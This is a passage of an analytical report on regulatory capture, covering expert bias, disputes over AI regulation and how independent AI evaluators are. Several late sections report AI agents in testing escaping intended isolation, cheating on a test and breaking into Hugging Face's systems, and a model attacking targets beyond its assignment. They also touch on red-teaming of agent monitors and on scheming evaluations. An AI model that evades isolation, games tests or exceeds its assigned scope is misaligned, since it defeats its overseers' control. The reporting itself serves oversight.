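where *f* is the chance of a warning when there is no risk. For independent experts *f* is 0.2, and for captured ones it is 0.9. If the legislator thinks it equally likely that the experts are independent or captured, *f* is the average of the two, 0.55.

| What the legislator thinks of the experts | Belief after a warning | Belief if they don't warn |
|---|---|---|
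| Independent | 66% | 5% |
| Equally likely to be independent or captured | 41% | 9% |
| Certainly captured | 30% | 30% |

Even if the legislator were certain that the experts were captured, her belief would only return to the 30% she started with. For a warning to push it below 30%, the experts would have to be more likely to warn when the batteries were safe than when they were dangerous, and a donor who wants warnings has no reason to arrange that. She might reasonably go below 30% if she learned that many independent engineers had studied the question and seen no danger, but her reason would then be their judgement, not the founder's money.

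Advice that goes against the suspected bias keeps most of its value. Under the coin-flip assumption, a warning raises the legislator's estimate by only 11 percentage points, but a failure to warn lowers it by 21, to 9%, because experts captured by the founder would rarely have stayed quiet. If she suspected the battery makers instead, she would learn far more from a warning than from a reassurance.

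A second expert's warning is weaker evidence if both experts depend on the same donor. Two warnings from independent experts would raise the legislator's belief to about 90%. If each expert had a separate 50% chance of being captured, two warnings would raise it to 53%. If there were instead a 50% chance that one donor had captured both experts, and otherwise neither, two warnings would raise it to 45%, barely more than a single warning would. This is a good reason to worry about a field with one large funder, even for someone who doubts that the funder has corrupted it.

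All these figures assume that the legislator has only the experts' word. If the adviser publishes a test in which six out of 40 old batteries caught fire, an engineer can inspect the method or repeat the test, and the adviser's employer has no effect on the result. The engineer should also ask whether the adviser ran other tests and left them out, since a biased adviser can mislead by choosing which accurate results to publish.

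Rejecting the fire test because of who paid for it would be the genetic fallacy. In 1941 C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining why he made the mistake without first showing that he made one.

People don't always separate attacks on a person from attacks on the evidence. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, showed scientific claims to 439 college students and, in a second experiment, to 199 adults. Each claim came with an attack on its evidence, an attack on the scientist who made it, or both. The results suggest that attacking the scientist may have as much effect as attacking the evidence. This isn't necessarily irrational, because a reader who has only the scientist's word loses her reason to believe the claim in either case. But she makes a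 mistake if she also has the data and ignores it because she distrusts the scientist.

Most legislators can't check a fire test themselves. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests questions that policymakers can ask instead: whether they can make sense of the arguments, which experts seem more credible, which side more experts support, whether anyone has relevant interests or biases, and what the experts' track records are. Possible capture is one consideration among several, but it also affects how much weight a majority deserves, as the example of two experts with one donor shows.

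### Who calls a process captured?

The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee tried to detect capture from the outside by studying rules that the US Department of Transportation made between 2002 and 2005. She inferred capture where an industry was disproportionately involved over a long period and consistently got its way, at least when this went against what other political actors wanted. Wallach objected that the data would look the same if businesses had won by having better arguments.

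In *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) examined 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents and asked interest groups whether they would call the process captured. She gave them a common definition so that they could not disagree merely because they understood the word differently. Groups that took part in the same rulemaking still gave different answers, and those that had achieved their policy goals were less likely to call it captured.

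Yackee's *Guidance on Regulatory Guidance* (2021), which covers the wider project, describes how she collected the data. Twenty of the policies began as proposed regulations and 21 as draft guidance, and the FDA finalised all of them between 2009 and 2014. A survey firm telephoned organisations that had commented on the policies and obtained 227 responses (38%). Two graduate students compared the comments with the FDA's texts to measure how far each organisation had succeeded.

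Yackee suggests that people who lose may use the word "capture" strategically, to discredit a regulation they dislike. Her results are consistent with that, with sincere bias, and with the losers being right. If an industry really had captured a rule, the losing groups would say so and the winners would have good reason to deny it. The data come from one agency, and the organisations that responded to the telephone survey may have had stronger feelings than the 62% that didn't.

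The losing side might also suspect capture without being biased. Suppose the legislator who gives the battery risk a 30% chance thinks the experts are equally likely to be independent or captured. After a warning, she should raise her estimate of capture from 50% to 69%, because captured experts were more likely than independent ones to say something she considers improbable. A colleague who already thought the risk 90% likely would raise his estimate only from 50% to 52%. Both are reasoning correctly, but the one who disagrees with the advice ends up much more suspicious of the adviser. Because her suspicion came partly from her own starting opinion, she can't count it as a further reason to think the batteries are safe.

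### Charges that no evidence could refute

Some accusers would treat any decision as evidence of capture. Wallach finds a selective version of this in Cuéllar's account of tobacco, in which only a refusal to regulate would have suggested capture. But Philip Morris lobbied for FDA regulation in the 2000s, and Cuéllar doesn't consider that the company may have wanted rules to deter new competitors. A critic with the opposite politics could call every new rule a favour to Philip Morris and every refusal to regulate sensible. Someone who combined the two arguments could attribute any decision to capture.

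Others dismiss the innocent explanation in advance. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas claimed to show that US workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on some firms, including small ones, than on others, and called this predation. They explicitly rejected the explanation that the uneven burden was an accidental by-product, partly because Congress had shown no interest in monitoring the agencies properly. But Congress would have shown just as little interest if it had been busy or had never noticed the effect on small firms.

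Cultural capture is especially hard to test because the captured person usually doesn't know about it. The adviser with friends at the battery company would sincerely deny that they had influenced her, so her denial is weak evidence. But if an accuser treats the denial as evidence of capture, she has no way to clear herself. Wallach complains that, in practice, Kwak's theory leads people to judge arguments for stricter financial rules on their merits but to dismiss arguments for looser rules as products of capture. This is somewhat unfair to Kwak, who admits that he usually can't prove his case, but others could use his idea this way.

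An accuser can avoid the problem by saying beforehand what would change his mind. Before the battery adviser reports, he might promise to drop the charge that manufacturers control her if she recommends a test with no exemptions. He might also agree that the founder did not simply buy a conclusion if the founder renews her contract after she advises against the bill. A charge that nothing could refute may still be true, since a careful briber leaves no trace. But by the rules of probability, an observation can make a charge more likely only if some other observation could have made it less likely.

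### The accuser's own money

Suppose a think tank reveals how the founder chose his adviser, and the battery makers turn out to fund the think tank. The legislators should be as skeptical of its unsupported claims as they are of the adviser's. But its funding does not make the founder's choice any fairer, and if the think tank has published his letters, anyone can read them. If the adviser responds only by pointing to her critics' donors, she has not answered the charge.

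Asking accusers to apply their own test to themselves is reasonable if it means using the same standard of evidence. A critic who says a tenth of the adviser's income is enough to compromise her should accept the same limit for himself. He should also consider more than his income, because an unpaid critic can still belong to a social circle or movement with a settled view of regulation.

Wallach objects to using accusations of capture in place of argument, but he comes close to making such an accusation himself. He suggests that scholars are redefining capture because they want more regulation, just as an earlier generation used the idea to promote deregulation. He may be right about what the scholars want, but their motives are not evidence of whether companies weaken the rules that bind them.

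Experts and their critics can be held to the same standard of evidence without having the same duty of disclosure. An adviser whom legislators rely on has more influence than a blogger who criticises her, so it is fair to require her to disclose more about her income and connections.

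## The charge that AI safety experts serve AI companies

Critics who say that AI safety experts serve AI companies make one of two arguments. Some argue that the experts' warnings of catastrophe lead governments to pass strict rules that the largest companies can afford to follow and their smaller rivals can't. Others argue that the experts' tests and research persuade governments that the companies already have the danger under control, so governments settle for voluntary promises. The two arguments predict opposite behaviour, but both allege regulatory capture, because in both the AI companies are the captors and profit is their motive.

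| | Entry barriers | Corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies want | Strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford | Voluntary rules, or none |
| What the experts contribute | Warnings that justify the rules | Tests and research that make promises look sufficient |
| What the companies should do about a safety bill | Support it and resist exemptions for small firms | Oppose or weaken it and point to their own safety work |

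AI companies may want different things, and the same company may want a strict rule one year and a weak one the next. Many critics who make this charge blame only the companies and regard the experts as honest people whom the companies find useful.

### Warnings as a barrier to entry

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate committee that the government license the most powerful AI models. Two weeks later he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Licences can keep out competitors, and several prominent people in the industry concluded that they were meant to.

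The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the accusation in an essay that June, using Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists. In his version, the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying for regulatory capture.

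Ng and LeCun accused companies and their leaders. Andreessen also accused the experts, describing them as people paid to predict doom. That is a different charge, because much of the experts' pay comes from donors who don't sell AI.

All three accusers had something to lose from strict rules. Andreessen is spending millions on a political agenda that benefits his firm's large AI portfolio, according to Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*. Ng starts and funds AI companies, and LeCun's employer was giving away its Llama models. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), cite Andreessen and LeCun among the accusers whose charges seem to serve their own interests. These interests are a reason to check the charges but not to dismiss them, as with Yackee's FDA groups.

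Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during an international AI safety summit in England in 2023, replied that not every safety rule is regulatory capture and that even challengers to the leading firms were asking governments to intervene. Challengers have less reason than market leaders to want barriers to entry, so their requests count against the charge, unless they expected to be large by the time the rules took effect.

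The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more careful version of the argument. It says many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and that accusing them of directly seeking to capture regulators would be unfair. In its account, their warnings make strict rules popular, and established companies then influence the details, for example by defining legal categories of developer so that most of the cost falls on other firms. Competition gives those companies a motive to do this. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind.

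This shows a motive and an opportunity, but R Street names no AI company that has obtained such a rule. It recommends private governance instead, including voluntary standards set by industry bodies. Critics who worry about corrosive capture say the industry wanted this all along.

### Sacks's case against Anthropic

David Sacks made the same kind of accusation against a single company, Anthropic. On 14 October 2025, Pietsch reported, he responded to a post on X by Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, by writing that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." Sacks is a political adviser and a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make their money from startups.

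According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, the dispute seems to have come from Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had "a slightly different view" in some. The company preferred a single federal standard and backed the state law only because Congress had not acted. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone, and compared them to food and medicine labels.

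Sacks's claim that Anthropic drove the surge in state AI regulation is the easiest part of his charge to check, and it looks exaggerated. R Street counts over 1,500 AI-related bills in state legislatures within a year. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 can't by itself explain the other bills. Sacks would need evidence that legislators in other states were following the company's lead.

His claim about motive is harder to judge. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". If the law's main effect were to protect established companies, more of them would probably have asked for it.

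This objection does not refute a narrower version of the charge. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic already had one. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks too, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its closest rivals. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires repeated steering, so a selfish position on one law would not meet it.

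### Metcalf's case for caution

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf focuses on how easily AI companies could capture regulation, rather than on what particular companies have done. His paper *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in *AI & Society* in August 2025, defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, he argues that AI safety is unusually vulnerable to capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few large firms hold most of the power. Captured rules could entrench those firms and harm smaller developers and the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, cites Metcalf for a similar list of conditions: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources.

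In various surveys, between 62% and 79% of people favour regulating AI. This doesn't reassure Metcalf, who thinks the design of the regulatory process matters as much as its goals. Most people who say in surveys that they want regulation will never read a bill's exemptions. Metcalf also reviews several proposals for reducing the risk of capture and finds them insufficient or underdeveloped.

These conditions seem to hold in AI, but they don't predict which kind of capture will occur. If only a company knows what its newest model can do, it could exaggerate the danger to obtain a licensing system or play it down to avoid one. The high stakes also make having no rules worse. A safety law that somewhat favours large companies may be only weakly captured and still worth having. Metcalf's argument is a good reason to read a bill closely, but it doesn't show that companies have captured any particular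 one.

### Safety work as a substitute for law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make nearly the opposite accusation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that software can reduce what the law costs a company. A company can design a product to escape an existing law, or it can try to influence future laws, which Wu thought was done mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that companies can also use safety technology to influence future laws.

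Their examples of companies escaping existing law mostly concern privacy. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match online advertising with purchases in shops, using encryption so that neither company saw the other's customer records. The companies presented this as protecting privacy. The arrangement also helped Google learn more about people's shopping, and it supported an argument that the data no longer identified anyone, so privacy law didn't apply.

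Critics cite evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, as one way of influencing future law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each promised to add safeguards if tests show that a model has certain dangerous capabilities. They present these tests as rigorous, but when legislators propose binding rules, the companies emphasise how young the science of testing is. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, an earlier California bill, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that this "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and companies then pay for more research on testing, which makes the voluntary promises look more credible.

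A company's safety tests may be good enough to guide its own decisions even if experts disagree too much about testing methods for a legislature to choose one, so a company can honestly hold both positions. But this disagreement is a reason for a flexible law rather than no law, because a statute could require companies to test their models and publish the results without specifying the test methods.

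In this account, safety experts in universities, independent evaluators and government institutes lend the tests credibility, though not necessarily dishonestly. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to a fund that gives independent researchers grants for safety work, including evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute often keeps its results confidential, so the public may learn that it tested a model without learning what it found. Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose bonds they rated. The comparison is much more apt for evaluators that AI companies pay than for one like METR, which says it accepts no money from them.

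Yew and Judge also use open-source models as an example. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for similar exceptions to SB 1047. Andreessen, Ng and LeCun also defend open-source models, so Yew and Judge's argument applies to some of the people who accuse AI safety advocates of capture.

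Yew and Judge argue that companies can use these techniques to avoid regulation, not that the techniques fail to protect people. Their account of how this could happen is clearer than their evidence that it has. The strongest evidence would be a binding rule that legislators were ready to pass but dropped because of a company's voluntary promises. Yew and Judge are both affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, a leading AI safety research group, so their criticism is partly a complaint by safety researchers about how companies use safety research.

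### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues also accuse the large AI companies of weakening regulation, and accuse governments of helping. They sorted the companies' tactics into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and the revolving door to "ethics washing", and found 249 instances in 100 news articles.

Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label on which they couldn't agree. Another team might well have settled on different labels.

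The choice of articles also affected the results. Twenty-five came from the researchers' own collection of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. The hand-picked articles averaged 3.2 mechanisms each, and the Reuters articles averaged 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 hand-picked articles but in about two of the 75 from Reuters.

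Birhane and colleagues state that they don't measure the extent of capture, or whether the tactics affected any regulation. That caveat is easy to miss, because they also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Some of their mechanisms wouldn't count as capture under this report's definition. For example, they include cases in which companies disregarded copyright or privacy law. A company that breaks a law hasn't captured its regulator unless its influence leads the regulator to treat it leniently.

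The study offers some evidence about what companies argue. Nearly half of the articles contained a justification for leaving AI alone or regulating it less. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Others appealed to national interest or competitiveness. None of the 11 recurring arguments was a warning of catastrophe, and the researchers' list of mechanisms includes playing down risks. This fits corrosive capture better than entry barriers. But researchers mainly worried about deregulation may have been less likely to notice a company using fear to get a rule it wanted.

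### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and a foundation. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks.

| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that raised it |
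|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. According to the interviewees, companies say that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China, or that it would force a choice between safety and innovation. Some interviewees also thought Anthropic's voluntary safety framework and the commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were setting the agenda for regulation. Yew and Judge make a similar argument. Advocacy was more familiar, and included private meetings and dinners. The 17 interviews can't show how common each channel is, partly because the interviewer gave people a list of mechanisms and asked which ones mattered.

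Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. An economist at a think tank said that a regulatory barrier "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars, since the cost already keeps most competitors out. Another interviewee said that AI companies weren't yet trying to build barriers because they hadn't succeeded commercially. Anthropic's valuation since then suggests that that reason no longer holds.

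Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues likewise warn against calling a policy captured while people are still debating it. Interviewees also showed little agreement on a public-interest baseline. Preventing harm came up as a goal of regulation in 15 interviews, but interviewees named 14 different goals in all, including innovation, privacy and competitiveness.

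The interviews also include evidence that companies and safety experts are often on opposite sides. One researcher said that some executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and promote engineers who say that people who really understand AI aren't afraid of it. Companies would have little reason to undermine the experts if they were relying on the experts' warnings to win protection from competitors.

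### Two California bills

SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. If the leading companies wanted a barrier to entry, the bill was a good opportunity, because few startups could have trained such a model anyway.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

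The bill could have hurt startups even though it didn't apply to them, and this was a better argument for opponents than the claim that small firms would have to comply. Many startups build their products on models that larger companies release for free, and a large company that feared liability for what others did with its model might stop releasing models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sold access to closed models, might have gained from this. But OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic's qualified support fits both self-interest and concern about safety.

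SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, was a milder law. It applies only to developers who train models with very large amounts of computing power, and its fullest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. To see why the revenue threshold matters, suppose that complying costs every company $5 million a year. Without the threshold, a startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 10% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05%. With the threshold, the startup would pay nothing. If its revenue grew to $600 million, it would pay about 0.8%, which would hardly keep it out of the market.

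Some people outside the AI companies support putting the burden on large firms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers of frontier AI as companies, rather than particular models or uses. Such a rule is nearly the opposite of a classic entry barrier because it burdens large firms. The threshold would still need monitoring, because a later legislature could lower it to cover smaller firms, and established companies would have a reason to support that change.

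Public positions may also be misleading. Wei and colleagues report that many AI companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Anthropic urged the US government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". That request doesn't contradict Anthropic's support for SB 53, since a company can want governments to adopt AI faster and also want developers to publish safety plans. But both positions are good for Anthropic's business, so we can infer little about its motives from them.

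### Money on both sides

In 2023, industry hired 85% of Washington's AI lobbyists, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Andreessen Horowitz announced that year that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One interviewee said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. More recently, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political committee that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote what Birhane and colleagues call "industry-friendly policies". In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safeguards.

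This spending shows that AI companies disagree about regulation, so "the industry" is too broad a name for the captor. Anthropic's donation could be part of the strategy that Sacks alleged, or it could reflect a sincere belief that AI needs safeguards. Its opponents' money could be an attempt at corrosive capture, or it could reflect a sincere belief that regulation would do more harm than good. The details of each committee's demands would be better evidence than its list of donors.

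In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety. Critics could see this as an attempt to build barriers against smaller rivals, or as corrosive capture, with OpenAI seeking a mild federal law to replace stricter state ones. OpenAI may also have become more worried about the technology. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing whether the rules would exempt small developers, how far they would go beyond OpenAI's current practice, and whether states could still pass tougher laws.

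### Where the experts and the companies parted ways

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers to warn of catastrophe, supported SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also signed a letter in favour of the bill, including some from companies that opposed it. This support is evidence against the charge that these experts serve the leading companies. Other experts, including LeCun and Ng, opposed the bill, but they had also criticised the warnings of catastrophe.

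Safety researchers and companies have also disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Amodei and OpenAI stressed that the science of testing was young, but the researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can become a way to delay regulation, as similar calls did with tobacco and climate change. Yew and Judge cite the three researchers' work to support the charge against industry.

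Neither disagreement rules out less visible influence. Researchers often need a company's computers to study the largest models, and one interviewee told Wei and colleagues that this encourages research useful to the company. Companies can also support academics who already agree with them. Holman and Bruner's study of the heart drugs shows how this can change a field without changing anyone's mind. An investigator could test whether this has happened in AI safety by checking whether researchers who depend on company money or computers recommend weaker rules than those who don't.

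## The charge that AI safety experts are too close to the companies they judge

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it needs their permission to study unreleased models, and some of its staff now work in their offices. If these ties have made METR lenient, the problem is cultural capture rather than bribery.

The strongest version of the charge covers the whole field. Company safety teams, outside evaluators and government institutes recruit from the same small group of people, so an evaluator may be judging a former colleague or a future employer. If the companies stop inviting her, she has little left to evaluate. Because the science of testing AI is unsettled, she constantly has to make judgement calls, which friendship or gratitude could influence without her noticing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between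 evaluators and companies.

Bass and Townhall complained about shared personnel, but people closer to the field worry more about access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence, said of evaluators' privileged access that "they know that it comes at a cost", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. In September 2026 evaluators published a letter asking for control of their own findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it.

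METR has admitted to part of the charge. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a footnote to its report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. The investigators knew that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The footnote describes a deliberate compromise rather than unnoticed influence, but the need for access still affected what METR wrote.

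### Careers and friendships

*Cultural capture among regulators* discusses five concepts: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. Networks are the easiest of these to document in AI safety, because people's careers are public. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the UK's AI Security Institute as research director. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. In 2024 the US Commerce Department chose Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, as head of AI safety at its own institute. Christiano had also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project before becoming a separate nonprofit. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

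These people held senior posts, but a few examples can't show how common such moves are. A government that wants to test advanced AI also has to hire people who understand it, and many of them learned the work at AI companies. The policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much the revolving door matters in AI. One compared the industry to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible experts had ties to industry or would seek a job there after government. Two others said it wasn't currently a major issue. The cases they named involved politics rather than safety research. For example, Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption that would have benefited it.

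Personal ties can also help evaluators. Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni worked at the evaluator Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak at the UK institute. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired them and a third employee for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that this was the reason. Balesni wrote of a "pervading fear to speak up and engage with third parties" among his former colleagues. If he is right, some OpenAI staff wanted evaluators to know more than the company wanted them to know.

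### Closeness and dependence on access

Evaluators do spend time with company staff. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days on the Hugging Face incident. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a Redwood employee. They found new weaknesses both times. Such contact is part of an evaluator's job, and a company that wants to fix its systems should welcome the results.

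Dependence on the companies is more worrying. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the Hugging Face investigation would cover, supplied the records and could redact anything that wasn't public. It also gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000. For its earlier Frontier Risk Report, METR let Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI decide which non-public evidence it could disclose, though the companies had no editorial control.

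Money could not easily replace this access. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, but donors cannot give it access to unreleased models. The government institutes have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary.

### Do evaluators identify with the companies?

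There is little evidence on whether the people who judge AI companies identify with them. Kwak thought bank regulators had identified with finance, but none of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry. Evaluators might instead identify with everyone who worries about AI risk, including the safety staff inside companies. They could then be hard on a company's executives but too trusting of its safety team. Researchers could test this by surveying evaluators, as Veltrop and de Haan surveyed Dutch financial supervisors.

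Status came up in seven of the 17 interviews, but mainly as an influence on politicians, some of whom want to be seen "with the cool tech CEO". It probably has less influence on an evaluator who used to work with the company's engineers.

### Who is missing

AI companies repeatedly use the same few outside evaluators. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed its outside testers as the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR and Apollo were also among the four organisations OpenAI chose in November 2026 to work inside the company. At Anthropic, METR has deeper access than any other outside evaluator.

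Neither of OpenAI's lists includes a consumer group, a trade union or a body that investigates industrial accidents. Their absence may affect which risks get attention. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that police, military and surveillance uses go ignored because developers focus on generating text and images. Evaluators who specialise in catastrophic risk might never raise this problem, even if they were independent of the companies.

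Avoidance means sidelining people who disagree, and the best evidence on it counts against the charge. In July 2025 the UK institute criticised many tests for "scheming", in which an AI model secretly works against its developers. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports the institute's finding that many of the tests "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack control conditions. The institute also compared them to 1970s studies in which excited researchers thought apes had learned sign language. David Sacks quickly used the criticism against the field. An institute anxious to protect its circle would be unlikely to publish such criticism. However, the institute was accusing researchers of exaggerating danger, so the episode is better evidence against groupthink about AI risk than against leniency towards companies.

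### What close evaluators published in 2026

If closeness had made evaluators lenient, they should rarely have embarrassed the companies. In 2026 they did so several times.

METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. It wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". It found that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk.

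In June METR declined to call its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The figures estimate how long a task the model can complete. The warning was as much about METR's measurements as about the model, so it shows METR's candour but is little evidence of whether METR is independent of OpenAI.

The Hugging Face report in August is stronger evidence. It said that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on a test. In September the UK institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had.

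METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its view that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a public comment that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

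Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might be glad to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. They would have less reason to welcome the finding that the company had understated the speed of improvement and perhaps missed its own warning sign.

These reports show that evaluators close to a company sometimes publish things it would dislike, but a more independent evaluator might still have been harsher or asked different questions. In the Hugging Face case, the agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. Readers therefore learned a lot about how the agents behaved but much less about whether OpenAI's managers had been careless.

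According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals to speed up too. This may be a good reason, but the public has to take METR's judgement on trust, so it matters more whether METR is too close to Anthropic.

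An investigator with access to the private reports could compare them with the published ones, and could also compare the questions evaluators proposed with those the companies accepted. For now, the companies' treatment of METR after its criticism offers a partial test. Anthropic gave METR more access in October than before, and OpenAI invited it back in November, though for a narrower study than METR had proposed. Criticism evidently did not end METR's access, but METR had considered the companies' reactions when it wrote the Hugging Face report, so we don't know how they would have responded to a blunter version.

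### Putting the evaluators inside

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed employee-level access and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

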